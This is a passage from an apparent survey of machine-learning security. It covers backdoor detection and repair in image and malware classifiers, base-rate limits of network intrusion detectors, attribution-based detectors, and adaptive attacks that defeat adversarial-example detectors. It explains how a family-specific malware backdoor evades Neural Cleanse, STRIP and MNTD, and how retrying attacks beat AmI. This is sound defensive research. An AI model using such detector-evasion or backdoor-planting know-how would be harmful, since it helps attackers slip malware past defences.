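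Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image models with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions were below 2. The method found the right target class every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 classes in one face-recognition model and one in another.

The recovered pattern did not always match the attacker's trigger. In the four models backdoored through their training data, it appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar. In the other two, the attackers had designed the trigger around particular neurons and then retrained the model. For those models, the search found patterns that activated the same backdoor but were in different places and about a tenth and a sixth as large as the originals.

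Large triggers could escape the test. On traffic signs, the anomaly index fell below 2 once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. The limit was higher for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, where Neural Cleanse still detected triggers covering 39 percent of the image. Wang and colleagues explain that with more classes, moving every input into a clean class generally takes a larger change, so a backdoor stands out more.

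### Why the outlier test cannot work with two classes

A typical malware classifier has only two classes, "benign" and "malicious". Call the smaller mask size a and the larger one b. The median of two numbers is their midpoint:

M = (a + b) / 2

Both sizes are the same distance from it:

|a − M| = |b − M| = (b − a) / 2

The MAD is the median of these two equal distances, so it is also (b − a) / 2. The anomaly index of each class is therefore

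[(b − a) / 2] / [1.4826 × (b − a) / 2] = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The index is about 0.67 whenever the two mask sizes differ, well below the cut-off of 2. A model with sizes of 5 and 500 gets the same index as a model with sizes of 20 and 21. If the sizes are equal, the MAD is zero and the index is undefined. Lowering the cut-off below 0.67 would not help, because the test would then flag every model whose two sizes differ.

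A third class makes the test meaningful, because the result then depends on the model. With sizes of 4, 60 and 70, the median is 60 and the MAD is 10, so the first class has an index of 3.8. Three numbers are still a poor basis for deciding what is normal.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) also concludes that existing methods of this kind don't apply to classifiers with only two classes. It proposes a statistic called expected transferability, where transferability means that a pattern found on some inputs also works on others. It reports that a single fixed threshold works across tasks, attacks and search algorithms, so a defender doesn't have to compare classes with one another. However, clean malware classifiers would still need to score below that threshold, and they may not, because they also have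 patterns that work on many malicious files.

### What the search finds in malware classifiers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on Android malware classifiers. Each app was a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission, and the search could add features but not remove them. Because the outlier test was useless here, they compared the sizes of the recovered patterns in clean and poisoned models. The backdoors in the poisoned models made malware from one family look benign:

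| Family protected by the backdoor | Features needed for "benign": clean model | Poisoned model | Features needed for "malicious": clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 21 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Leadbolt | 21 | 20 | 6 | 7 |
| Tencentprotect | 21 | 22 | 7 | 8 |

Each pattern worked on more than 99 percent of the samples. Even in a clean model, adding 21 features was enough to make almost any malware look benign. This is a large change, since the average app has about 50 features, but the attackers' triggers for these three families were about as large, with 20, 18 and 23 features in the main experiments.

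A defender who suspected the class with the smaller pattern would choose "malicious" in all six models and be wrong about all three poisoned ones. Comparing a suspect model with a clean one wouldn't help either, because the "benign" pattern needed more features in two of the three poisoned models than in their clean counterparts.

Yes-or-no features also cause a problem that images don't have. A mask value of 0.5 makes a pixel a little lighter or darker, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Yang and colleagues therefore converted mask values above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. This rounding can break a pattern that worked before, and searching only over whole values is harder because the search can no longer follow gradients. Neural Cleanse also needs gradients from the classifier, which decision trees don't provide.

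Like masking, the search can produce inputs that could never exist, such as a program with many imported functions but an empty import table. A small pattern of this kind shows something about how the model behaves on impossible inputs, but not whether an attacker has a usable trigger.

On EMBER, an unrestricted search for a trigger could easily return a pattern made mostly of features that no attacker could set. Yang and colleagues count only 35 of the 2,351 features in EMBER's first version as ones that an attacker can modify directly. The others come from hashing, which compresses long lists of names and other details into a fixed set of numbers. Only 17 of the 35 can change without affecting other features.

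The defender could restrict the search to features the attacker can modify, but would have to guess which features those are. Yang and colleagues showed how this guess can fail when they built working Android triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps. A piece of code often changes several features at once, so the attacker is not limited to features that change independently.

Wang and colleagues said the main open question about their method was whether it would generalise beyond images. They expected the basic idea to carry over, but thought each new field would need its own description of a trigger and its own measure of how vulnerable a class is.

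### A backdoor that protects one malware family

Another weakness of Neural Cleanse is that its search relies on the trigger working on every input. Jigsaw Puzzle exploits this. Malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor that responds to the trigger combined with features that one family's samples already share. The trigger alone is meant to leave other malware classified as malicious.

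The attack was tested on ten malware families, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. It was clean-label, and the poisoned samples made up 0.1 percent of the training set. The trigger got between 74 and 98 percent of the chosen family's malware past the classifier. It also worked on 9 to 66 percent of other malware, depending on the family, so it was only partly selective. Performance on ordinary apps hardly changed, with F1 scores of 0.923 to 0.928 compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

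A search for a universal trigger misses the backdoor because the Leadbolt trigger rarely works on other malware. Neural Cleanse keeps only patterns that work on more than 99 percent of the samples. The Leadbolt trigger worked on 93 percent of Leadbolt malware but only 9 percent of other malware, so the search would reject it and keep adding features until the classifier labeled almost every sample benign. The resulting pattern would be of a kind that also exists in clean models.

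Yang and colleagues also tried three other defences. STRIP blends a suspicious input with many clean ones and checks whether the label stays the same, as it should if a trigger is overriding everything else. MNTD trains thousands of small clean and backdoored models, then trains another model to tell the two groups apart from their answers to a set of test inputs. For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran both on a conventional backdoor that worked on all malware:

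| Defence | AUC, conventional backdoor | AUC, Jigsaw Puzzle (three families) |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.80 | 0.40–0.49 |
| MNTD | 0.96 | 0.52–0.55 |

Both defences did no better than chance against Jigsaw Puzzle. MNTD had worked well against the blended trigger of Severi and colleagues on EMBER, with an AUC of 0.92, so malware alone doesn't explain the failure. It still failed when Yang and colleagues built the Jigsaw Puzzle triggers from real code, even after they gave it the exact list of 2,171 features the attacker could use.

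However, MNTD's training examples used random triggers meant to work on all malware. A defender who knew about Jigsaw Puzzle could add examples of backdoors that protect one family. Yang and colleagues did not test this, so their results show that the attack evades the existing version of MNTD but leave open whether an adapted version could detect it.

The third defence, activation clustering, did not distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. It flags a class as poisoned if the smaller of its two clusters holds less than 35 percent of the samples. It flagged the malware class in all six models, although that class contained no poisoned samples. It also flagged the benign class in two of the three poisoned models and two of the three clean ones.

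A defender could instead run a separate trigger search for each malware family. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar search for backdoors that affect only some classes, and it worked in one test on handwritten digits. With 400 families in the Android dataset, separate searches would also give the outlier test hundreds of mask sizes to compare instead of two. But some families naturally resemble harmless apps more than others, so an unusually small mask might not indicate a backdoor. Yang and colleagues mention this defence without testing it, and point out that an attacker could split a family into smaller groups with a different backdoor for each. An attacker could also protect only new variants that the defender has never seen.

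### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

If the trigger is so hard to find, a defender might try to remove its effect without knowing what it is. The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little longer on clean data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, found that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves malware backdoors intact, and developed a more aggressive version. It has two stages:

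1. **Find the suspicious weights.** PBP trains a new network on clean data. It rewards the network for classifying files correctly and for matching the average and spread of the suspect model's activations in each layer. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the backdoor has distorted these statistics, so a network that imitates them must rebuild part of the backdoor. PBP marks the 5 percent of weights with the largest gradients during this training.
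2. **Push those weights the wrong way.** PBP returns to the suspect model, adds random noise to its weights and fine-tunes it on clean data. In alternate rounds it reverses the updates to the marked weights, so that they move away from the values that training would normally favour. The normal rounds in between help the model recover its accuracy.

The method never uses a trigger, so it doesn't matter whether the backdoor protects all malware or one family. It only works on neural networks with batch normalisation, a common type of layer that stores the average and spread of its inputs, so it can't repair a LightGBM classifier.

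Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on the blended trigger in EMBER and on a Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor that protected the largest family in the Android dataset. They set aside 10 percent of the training data as clean data for the repair:

| Dataset and share poisoned | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
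| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| EMBER, 2% | 99.4% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android, 2% | 99.5% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that attack success fell from 100 percent to almost zero, which fits the best Android result but none of the EMBER results. PBP still did far better on EMBER than the five other fine-tuning methods tested, which all left attack success above 99 percent. On the Android data, two of those methods almost eliminated the backdoor when 2 percent of the training data was poisoned, but none of the five cut attack success below 70 percent when 0.5 percent was poisoned.

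The EMBER results are hard to read as evidence that PBP removed a backdoor. With the same trigger added, 70 percent of malware samples evaded a model that had never trained on poisoned data. PBP brought attack success well below that level, so it must have done more than restore the model to its clean state. Nguyen and colleagues report that the repaired models flag more harmless files as malicious. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier being stricter overall, and they don't compare PBP with a clean model that uses a stricter threshold. The Android results are better evidence that PBP removes backdoors, because the trigger used there hardly ever fooled a clean model.

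The loss of accuracy also matters more than it seems. Half the files in the EMBER test set are harmless. If the drop from 99.0 to 96.6 percent is all false positives, the repaired model wrongly flags an additional 5 percent or so of the harmless files, roughly 50 times the 0.1 percent limit on false positives for many uses. On the Android data, another 20 rounds of training after the repair brought accuracy back to between 97.5 and 98.2 percent, and attack success stayed below 9 percent.

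### How much clean data the repair needs

PBP still cut attack success to 4 percent or less with clean data equal to 1 percent of the Android training set, a little under 1,000 apps. But accuracy fell to 91.3 percent in the test with the lowest poisoning rate. About 90 percent of the apps in this dataset are harmless, so a model that labeled every app harmless would be almost as accurate.

The clean data also has to contain enough malware, drawn from enough families. When the malware came from only three families, the backdoor's attack success rate was still 100 percent, but with about 30 families or more it was at most 1.3 percent. When there was only one malicious app for every 100 harmless ones, the rate was still 49 percent.

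Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting the samples from public malware archives or reusing part of the original training data. Either source could contain poisoned files. PBP assumes that the defender has checked the samples, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned repair data to future work.

### Working without the trigger

Nguyen and colleagues could measure attack success because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered malware to test the model on. Accuracy on clean files helps little, because a backdoored model also classifies those well. The defender might run PBP on a model that never had a backdoor and accept more false alarms without any benefit, or run it on a backdoored model and not notice that the repair data had too few malware families.

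Knowing the trigger also makes a model easier to repair. Wang and colleagues added their recovered patterns to some clean training images, kept the correct labels and trained each model for one more pass through the data. Attack success fell from at least 97 percent to less than 7 percent in all six models. The same procedure without the patterns left attack success above 93 percent in the four models backdoored through their training data.

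Defenders can also use a recovered pattern to protect a model before repairing it. Wang and colleagues built a filter that blocks inputs that activate the same neurons as the pattern. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, it missed less than 2 percent of triggered images in those four models. It missed 4 and 29 percent in the two models where the recovered pattern differed most from the real trigger, so an approximate trigger is not always good enough.

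For a security company, the trigger would also be evidence about the attack. Analysts could search old files for it to find malware that the classifier had already let through, and search the training set to find who submitted the poisoned samples. If the backdoor protected only one malware family, they could identify it from the triggered files. PBP provides none of this information, because it identifies suspicious weights, which analysts can't search for in files. A company that still has the training data could try to find the trigger there with MDR, but a customer who bought only the finished model could not.

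## What reported detection rates mean in an operating network

Researchers usually test detectors of evasive inputs on data in which manipulated samples are common, often half of the total. Such samples are probably rare in an operating network, so about 98 percent of the alarms from a detector with excellent test results may be false. The test results may also overstate how well the detectors work, because many test attacks were unrealistic and some datasets have serious flaws.

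### How rarity changes a result

Suppose a network carries a million flows, of which 100 are evasive. A detector catches 99 percent of the evasive flows and wrongly flags 0.45 percent of the others, roughly the rates that Sharma and colleagues report. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 4,500 false ones, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be right. This example is an illustration, and no study has measured its result.

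The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of flows that are evasive, then

precision = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

In a test where half the samples are evasive, the same detector has a precision of 99.5 percent. For half its alarms to be correct in the million-flow network, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 percent. A test on 10,000 independent clean samples is too small to establish a rate that low, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be 0.03 percent, or 300 false alarms per million flows.

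Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits it and assumes that an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, so checking the 4,500 false alarms would take 375 hours. A million flows is also a small amount of traffic. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured rate of 340 flows per second on a small industrial test network, which would produce a million flows in 49 minutes.

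Alemayehu and colleagues built a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. They used its test results to calculate what would happen if one flow in a thousand belonged to an attack:

| Dataset and intended limit on false positives | Alarms that are right | False alarms per hour | Attack samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019, 1% | 14% | about 7,400 | 0.08% |
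| CIC-DDoS2019, 0.1% | 79% | about 310 | 0.11% |
| CICIoT23, 1% | 9% | about 12,000 | 0.35% |
| CICIoT23, 0.1% | 44% | about 1,500 | 0.50% |

The stricter limit barely lowered this detector's detection rate. The rates of explanation-based detectors may fall further, since ML-LOO and PASA both missed many evasive images in some tests at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

A defender can't count on staying within the intended false positive limit either. Alemayehu and colleagues show that when a threshold is set on clean validation data, the false positive rate exceeds the limit about half the time, even if new traffic follows the same distribution. Samples from one recording also resemble each other, so their 469,029 test samples from CICIoT23 contained only about as much information as 25,000 independent ones. The measured false positive rate was 0.99 percent, with a 95 percent interval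 of 0.42 to 1.74 percent.

A new detector would add alarms to a queue that is often already long. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the alerts at a real security operations centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), they found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent (about 2 to 13) were true attacks. Another 27 percent were failed attempts, and 49 percent were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason.

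Counting each flow separately can make the problem look worse than it is. One attack may produce many flows, and the defender may need to catch only one of them. Grouping alarms by source also reduces the number to check. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its designers expected. They still preferred having analysts sift through the alarms to risking missed attacks, which is reasonable only if the analysts have time.

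### Test attacks that break the rules of network traffic

The standard test attacks work in feature space, where they can produce numbers that no real traffic would. Here is an invented example of a UDP flow, in which every packet is 80 bytes long, before and after such an attack:

| Feature | Before | After | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses UDP | 1 | 0.95 | The value must be 0 or 1 |
| SYN flags, which exist only in TCP | 0 | 0.05 | A UDP flow cannot have any |
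| Number of packets | 12 | 12.4 | Packets come in whole numbers |
| Smallest packet | 80 | 84 | It is larger than the average |
| Average packet | 80 | 76 | It is smaller than the smallest |

A few lines of code that check simple rules could catch all of these errors without a classifier or attributions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues sort such rules into four kinds, which cover the values a feature may take, the order of related features (the maximum is at least the mean), the fields each protocol allows, and features that the software calculates from others. A detector that catches these test attacks may only be reacting to broken rules, in which case it could do worse on real evasive traffic.

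But the rules have to fit the dataset. A decision tree that Alemayehu and colleagues trained on CICIoT23 splits the count of SYN flags at 0.005. Decision trees normally place a split between two values that occur in the data, so the counts are probably fractional averages over many packets. A check that required whole numbers would flag ordinary traffic in this dataset.

A validity check is also not enough on its own. El-Mahmoud and colleagues corrected the flows from their FGSM attacks to obey their validity rules, and about half of the attacks at one typical strength still worked. A check of the same rules would let these flows through, but attributions might help to catch them.

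A flow can obey the rules and still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe two further tests but ran neither. The first is whether the combination of values resembles observed traffic, and the second is whether some real sequence of packets would produce it. The second requirement separates problem space from feature space, and it can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker who has to send real packets can't set every feature freely, so the altered flow may contain fewer oddities for a detector to find. But changing real traffic also has side effects. Delaying packets, for instance, changes the flow's duration and packet rate as well as the gaps between packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti found that saving altered timings as a real recording undid much of the evasion.

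### What an explanation adds to the raw features

An attribution vector is calculated from the input and the classifier, so it contains no information about the flow that the raw features lack. It can still make an attack easier to see by giving more weight to the features the classifier uses. For a linear classifier with weights wᵢ and baseline x′, both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with a single baseline, give

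φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a linear classifier, the attribution signature is just the raw features, shifted and rescaled. An autoencoder that measures squared errors on this signature effectively multiplies each feature's squared error by wᵢ², where wᵢ is the classifier's weight for that feature. This makes changes to influential features stand out, but it hides changes to features that the classifier ignores, including impossible values. With a neural network, attributions also reflect how features interact, which a detector working on raw features would have to learn.

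No published study appears to compare the two approaches on the same evasive network traffic. The nearest comparison is on images, where Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against MagNet, a detector that reconstructs the raw image. MagNet did better on handwritten digits and PASA on more complex photographs. Bhusal and colleagues did not include MagNet in their traffic test.

This gap matters because simple methods often do well in security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a simple linear classifier outperformed a neural network at finding software vulnerabilities, on the neural network's own dataset. Researchers could test the value of explanations by running four detectors on the same realistic flows at the same false positive rate, with one detector each for validity rules, raw features, the classifier's output and attributions.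 If the attribution detector caught nothing that the other three missed, there would be little reason to use it.

### Why the same flow can get different explanations

A signature detector relies on ordinary inputs getting similar explanations each time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues examined how much explanations depend on how they are computed. They used four intrusion datasets, three kinds of classifier (a neural network, a random forest and the boosted-tree method XGBoost) and four explainers: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations on an input with those on a reference input. They ran each explainer in a standard version and a protocol-aware version that took more account of the rules of network traffic.

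The choice of explainer alone can greatly change the result. On one dataset, LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings for the same neural network had a rank correlation of −0.137.

Attributions also depend on the baseline or background data. Suppose a linear classifier adds 0.02 to its malicious score for each packet, and a flow has 30 packets. For the same flow, the packet count gets an attribution of 0.40 against a background that averages 10 packets and −0.20 against one that averages 40. Sharing a reference can also make explainers agree. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both used a training example near the decision boundary as their reference, and their rank correlation was above 0.9 on three datasets. El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't independently confirm that either explanation is correct.

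Correlated features also make explanations ambiguous. If features a and b always have the same value, a classifier that computes a and one that computes 0.5a + 0.5b give identical scores. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to a for the first classifier and splits it equally between a and b for the second. Retraining can cause similar shifts on real data. When Alemayehu and colleagues trained a decision tree on CICIoT23 ten times with different random seeds, the sets of the five most important features had an average overlap of only 0.46, where 1 means identical. A defender who retrains the classifier should therefore recompute the clean signatures and retrain the detector.

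Many explainers make this worse by querying the classifier on impossible flows. Standard SHAP, for example, may combine the protocol of a UDP flow with the flags of a TCP flow. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explainer avoids the problem if it queries only valid flows. If two classifiers return the same information on every valid flow, and the explainer runs on both with the same input and random seed, its first query is the same for both. Both classifiers then return the same result, so the second query is also the same, and so on until the explanations match.

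Two classifiers can give the same score to every valid flow and still get different explanations. Suppose valid flows always have v = 0, and compare the classifiers f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v. Both give every valid flow a score of 0, but their gradients with respect to v, which a gradient-based explainer may use, are 0 and 1.

Methods such as LIME use random sampling, so their explanations can vary between runs. The protocol-aware version was less repeatable than standard LIME on two of the four datasets, but on the other two it raised the average overlap between runs from 0.31 to 0.58. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed both the sampling and the rule corrections, so their results don't show which change mattered.

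They also tested whether the features with high attributions were the ones that changed the classifier's score when replaced by average values. In 5 of 12 comparisons, switching to protocol-aware LIME reversed the sign of the relationship between attribution and score change. The test is uncertain, though, because replacing values with averages can create impossible flows.

If the signatures of clean inputs vary randomly, a detector needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and smaller manipulations may then pass. Averaging many explanations reduces the noise, but *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing so many takes a lot of computation. The versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT that El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested had no random variation, so they are safer choices in this respect.

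### Flaws in the test datasets

Sharma and colleagues obtained their near-perfect results using CIC-IoT2023, a dataset also called CICIoT23. Alemayehu and colleagues examined 40 of the dataset's files and found two problems directly relevant to those results.

First, only about 2.35 percent of the records in the dataset are harmless. Sharma and colleagues don't report the mix in their 10,000 clean test samples, but if they drew them at random from the dataset, about 235 were harmless. In that case, any number of the 45 false positives could be harmless flows, so the false positive rate on harmless traffic could be anywhere from 0 to 19 percent. The 0.45 percent in the million-flow example may therefore be far too low.

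Second, the feature meant to record the time between packets probably doesn't. Its values are much too large for the gaps between packets in a flood, and Alemayehu and colleagues think it behaves more like an index of when the recording took place. This feature's rank shifted the most in Sharma and colleagues' tests. If it doesn't measure packet timing, an attacker who altered real packets might not affect it in the same way, and the detector would lose one of its clearest signals.

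Other datasets have different flaws. In Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial traffic, 99.8 percent of the test records that Alemayehu and colleagues used also appeared in the training data, so a detector can do well on that test by memorising. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) examines problems in CIC-IDS2017, and *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examines problems in both CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used both datasets but don't report which releases. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) warn in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that many recent datasets remain largely unanalysed, so a newer one isn't necessarily safer.

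Malware datasets can mislead in the same way. Arp and colleagues trained Android malware classifiers on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. When all the apps came from Google Play, another classifier's detection rate fell from 88 to 73 percent, while its accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent. Arp and colleagues recommend using explanations to find such shortcuts. A signature detector would miss them because it would learn them as part of the normal pattern.

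Classifiers that do well on one dataset can fail on other traffic. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports that a machine-learning classifier raised one correct alert on a laboratory recording with 105 attacks. Suricata, which uses written rules, detected 61 but also raised 97 false alarms. *HIDBench* (2026) tested how well language models find attacks in computer activity logs. Switching to a harder dataset lowered their average precision from 0.84 to 0.24 on one type of system and from 0.78 to 0.07 on another. Neither study tested an explanation-based detector, but such detectors depend on the classifiers they explain.

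### The cost of explaining every flow

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured the average time per explanation. The table uses their figures for the neural network to estimate the time needed to explain a million flows, or just 4,600 flagged ones, one after another:

| Explainer | Milliseconds each | A million flows | 4,600 flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 10 seconds | under 1 second |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 12 minutes | 3 seconds |
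| Protocol-aware DeepLIFT | 6.7 | 1.9 hours | 31 seconds |
| Protocol-aware Integrated Gradients | 54.6 | 15 hours | 4 minutes |
| SHAP | 65.1 | 18 hours | 5 minutes |
| LIME | 92.2 | 26 hours | 7 minutes |
| Protocol-aware SHAP | 828.8 | 9.6 days | 1.1 hours |
| Protocol-aware LIME | 1,690.6 | 20 days | 2.2 hours |

For tree classifiers, El-Mahmoud and colleagues report that SHAP took 0.10 milliseconds with XGBoost and 13.9 milliseconds with a random forest. They don't report their hardware, so the differences between methods are more useful than the exact times. Sharma and colleagues describe their SHAP detector as suitable for devices with limited resources but give no timings.

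At 340 flows per second, a system that handles one flow at a time has about 2.9 milliseconds for each. On the industrial gateway that Alemayehu and colleagues tested, the classifier alone took that long on average. Explaining every flow there would require a very fast explainer and spare processor cores. PASA would need two attributions per flow, because it also explains a noisy copy of the flow.

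Explaining only the classifier's alerts would take much less computation, and even the slowest method in the table could handle a few thousand a day. This could help analysts understand the alerts, but it would not catch evasive flows, which raise no alert because the classifier has wrongly labeled them harmless.

A defender could instead use a first filter that needs little computation, such as validity rules or an anomaly detector on the raw features, and generate explanations only for the flows it flags. Suppose the filter flags 10,000 of the million flows, including 90 of the 100 evasive ones. If the explanation-based detector keeps its 99 percent detection rate and 0.45 percent false positive rate, it raises 89 true alarms and about 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. But the filter selects unusual flows, and the harmless ones may well have unusual attributions too.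 If that increased the false positive rate to 20 percent, there would be about 2,000 false alarms and only 4 percent of the alarms would be right.

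## Testing detectors against attackers who know them

Nearly all the detection rates in the previous sections were measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. When researchers retested image detectors with attacks that were, the rates usually fell sharply, in one case from 99 percent to about 2 percent. Attributions may be harder to imitate than other signals because they have to sum to the model's output. But the proof of this compares an input with its clean original, which a defender doesn't have. Most attribution-based detectors for security data were never tested by their designers against attacks built to evade them.

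### What an adaptive attack tests

An ordinary attack such as PGD changes an input until the classifier gets it wrong. It doesn't try to avoid the detector, so whether the detector flags the result is a matter of chance. Suppose 10,000 altered versions of a malicious file would fool the classifier, and the detector would flag 9,900. An attack that picks a version at random fails 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for one of the 100 that the detector would miss.

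An adaptive attack carries out that search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that someone builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence. Only the threat model limits the attacker. This is a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. In general form, the tester looks for an altered input x′, within the permitted changes, that minimises

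L_label(x′) + λ L_detector(x′)

The first term is small when the classifier gives x′ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second term is small when the detector detects nothing unusual, and λ sets the weight of this term. For Sharma and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, the second term would depend on the reconstruction error.

A successful search proves that an undetected evasive input exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the tester may have chosen a poor objective or searched badly. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each input. For example, if three attacks each evade a detector on a different 30 percent of inputs, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90 percent, even though the detector stops each attack on 70 percent.

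*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the finished detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

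Security researchers normally assume that the attacker at least knows how a defence works. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) quote Claude Shannon's version of this rule, "The enemy knows the system". This is realistic for malware detection because malware authors can buy the same antivirus products as everyone else.

### Ten image detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attack that ignored them. Against attacks aimed at them, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Three of the detectors show how the results changed as the test became harder:

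| How the detector works | Simple attacks caught | Stronger attack caught, attacker unaware | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has an extra "adversarial" class (digits) | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 100% evaded |
| A second network reads the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81%, with 28% false positives | complete evasion |
| Random neurons switch off, and unstable predictions count as suspicious (digits) | 96% | 75% | 98% evaded |

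The main mistake was to rely on weak attacks. Several designers had used FGSM, which its inventors meant to demonstrate a weakness in neural networks, not to be a strong attack. Some of the drop in the middle column may come from reimplementation, because seven of the ten detectors had no public code and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. They found the detector in the second row particularly difficult to train.

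The detector in the third row also shows how an adaptive test can mislead. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, the detector caught 60 percent of the images. They realised that their objective was poorly suited to the search method, wrote a better one and evaded the detector 98 percent of the time. A designer who stopped after the first attempt could have reported a fairly robust defence.

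Another detector looked for patterns that rarely occur in natural images. On MNIST, it detected attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but only because they left faint marks in the blank borders around the digits. Attackers can avoid this by leaving the borders unchanged, and on CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame, the difference between attacked and clean images disappeared. Traffic detectors may have the same problem if they react to feature values that no real flow could have.

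Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attack can fool one network, it can probably fool two. The same weakness could affect the supervised detector of Fidel and colleagues, a neural network that takes SHAP signatures as input, and perhaps also autoencoders trained on clean signatures.

Keeping details of the detector from the attacker didn't help much either. In a limited-knowledge test of the detector in the first row, the attacker trained a copy on different data, made images that fooled the copy, and used them on the real detector. This worked 98 percent of the time, and the images had to be altered only 4 percent more than images made to fool an unprotected classifier.

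Randomly switching neurons off was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them. PASA adds random noise to each input, so it may gain some protection in the same way.

### AmI and the attacker who tries again

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI for face recognition. They assumed that a network recognises a genuine photograph by features that people can also see, such as the eyes and nose, while attacks work through neurons with no such meaning. They identified the neurons tied to visible features and made a second version of the network with those neurons strengthened and the others weakened. AmI flags an image if the two versions identify different people in it. They reported that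 it caught 94 percent of images from seven kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 9.91 percent.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini attacked only the original network, then checked whether AmI's second version of it gave the same wrong answer, and tried again if it didn't. This succeeded for every image, after a median of 25 attempts, and reduced AmI's detection rate to zero.

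The two results are more compatible than they look. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means that AmI caught about 97 percent of individual attempts. Even so high a detection rate gives little protection against an attacker who can check each result in private and try again. Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence. It did alter the images without using AmI, but it needed AmI's verdicts to choose among them.

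Tao and colleagues made the mistake of not including a threat model in their paper to say what kind of attacker AmI should stop. They told Carlini privately that they had meant to limit the change to each pixel to 1 percent of its range, about a third of the usual limit.

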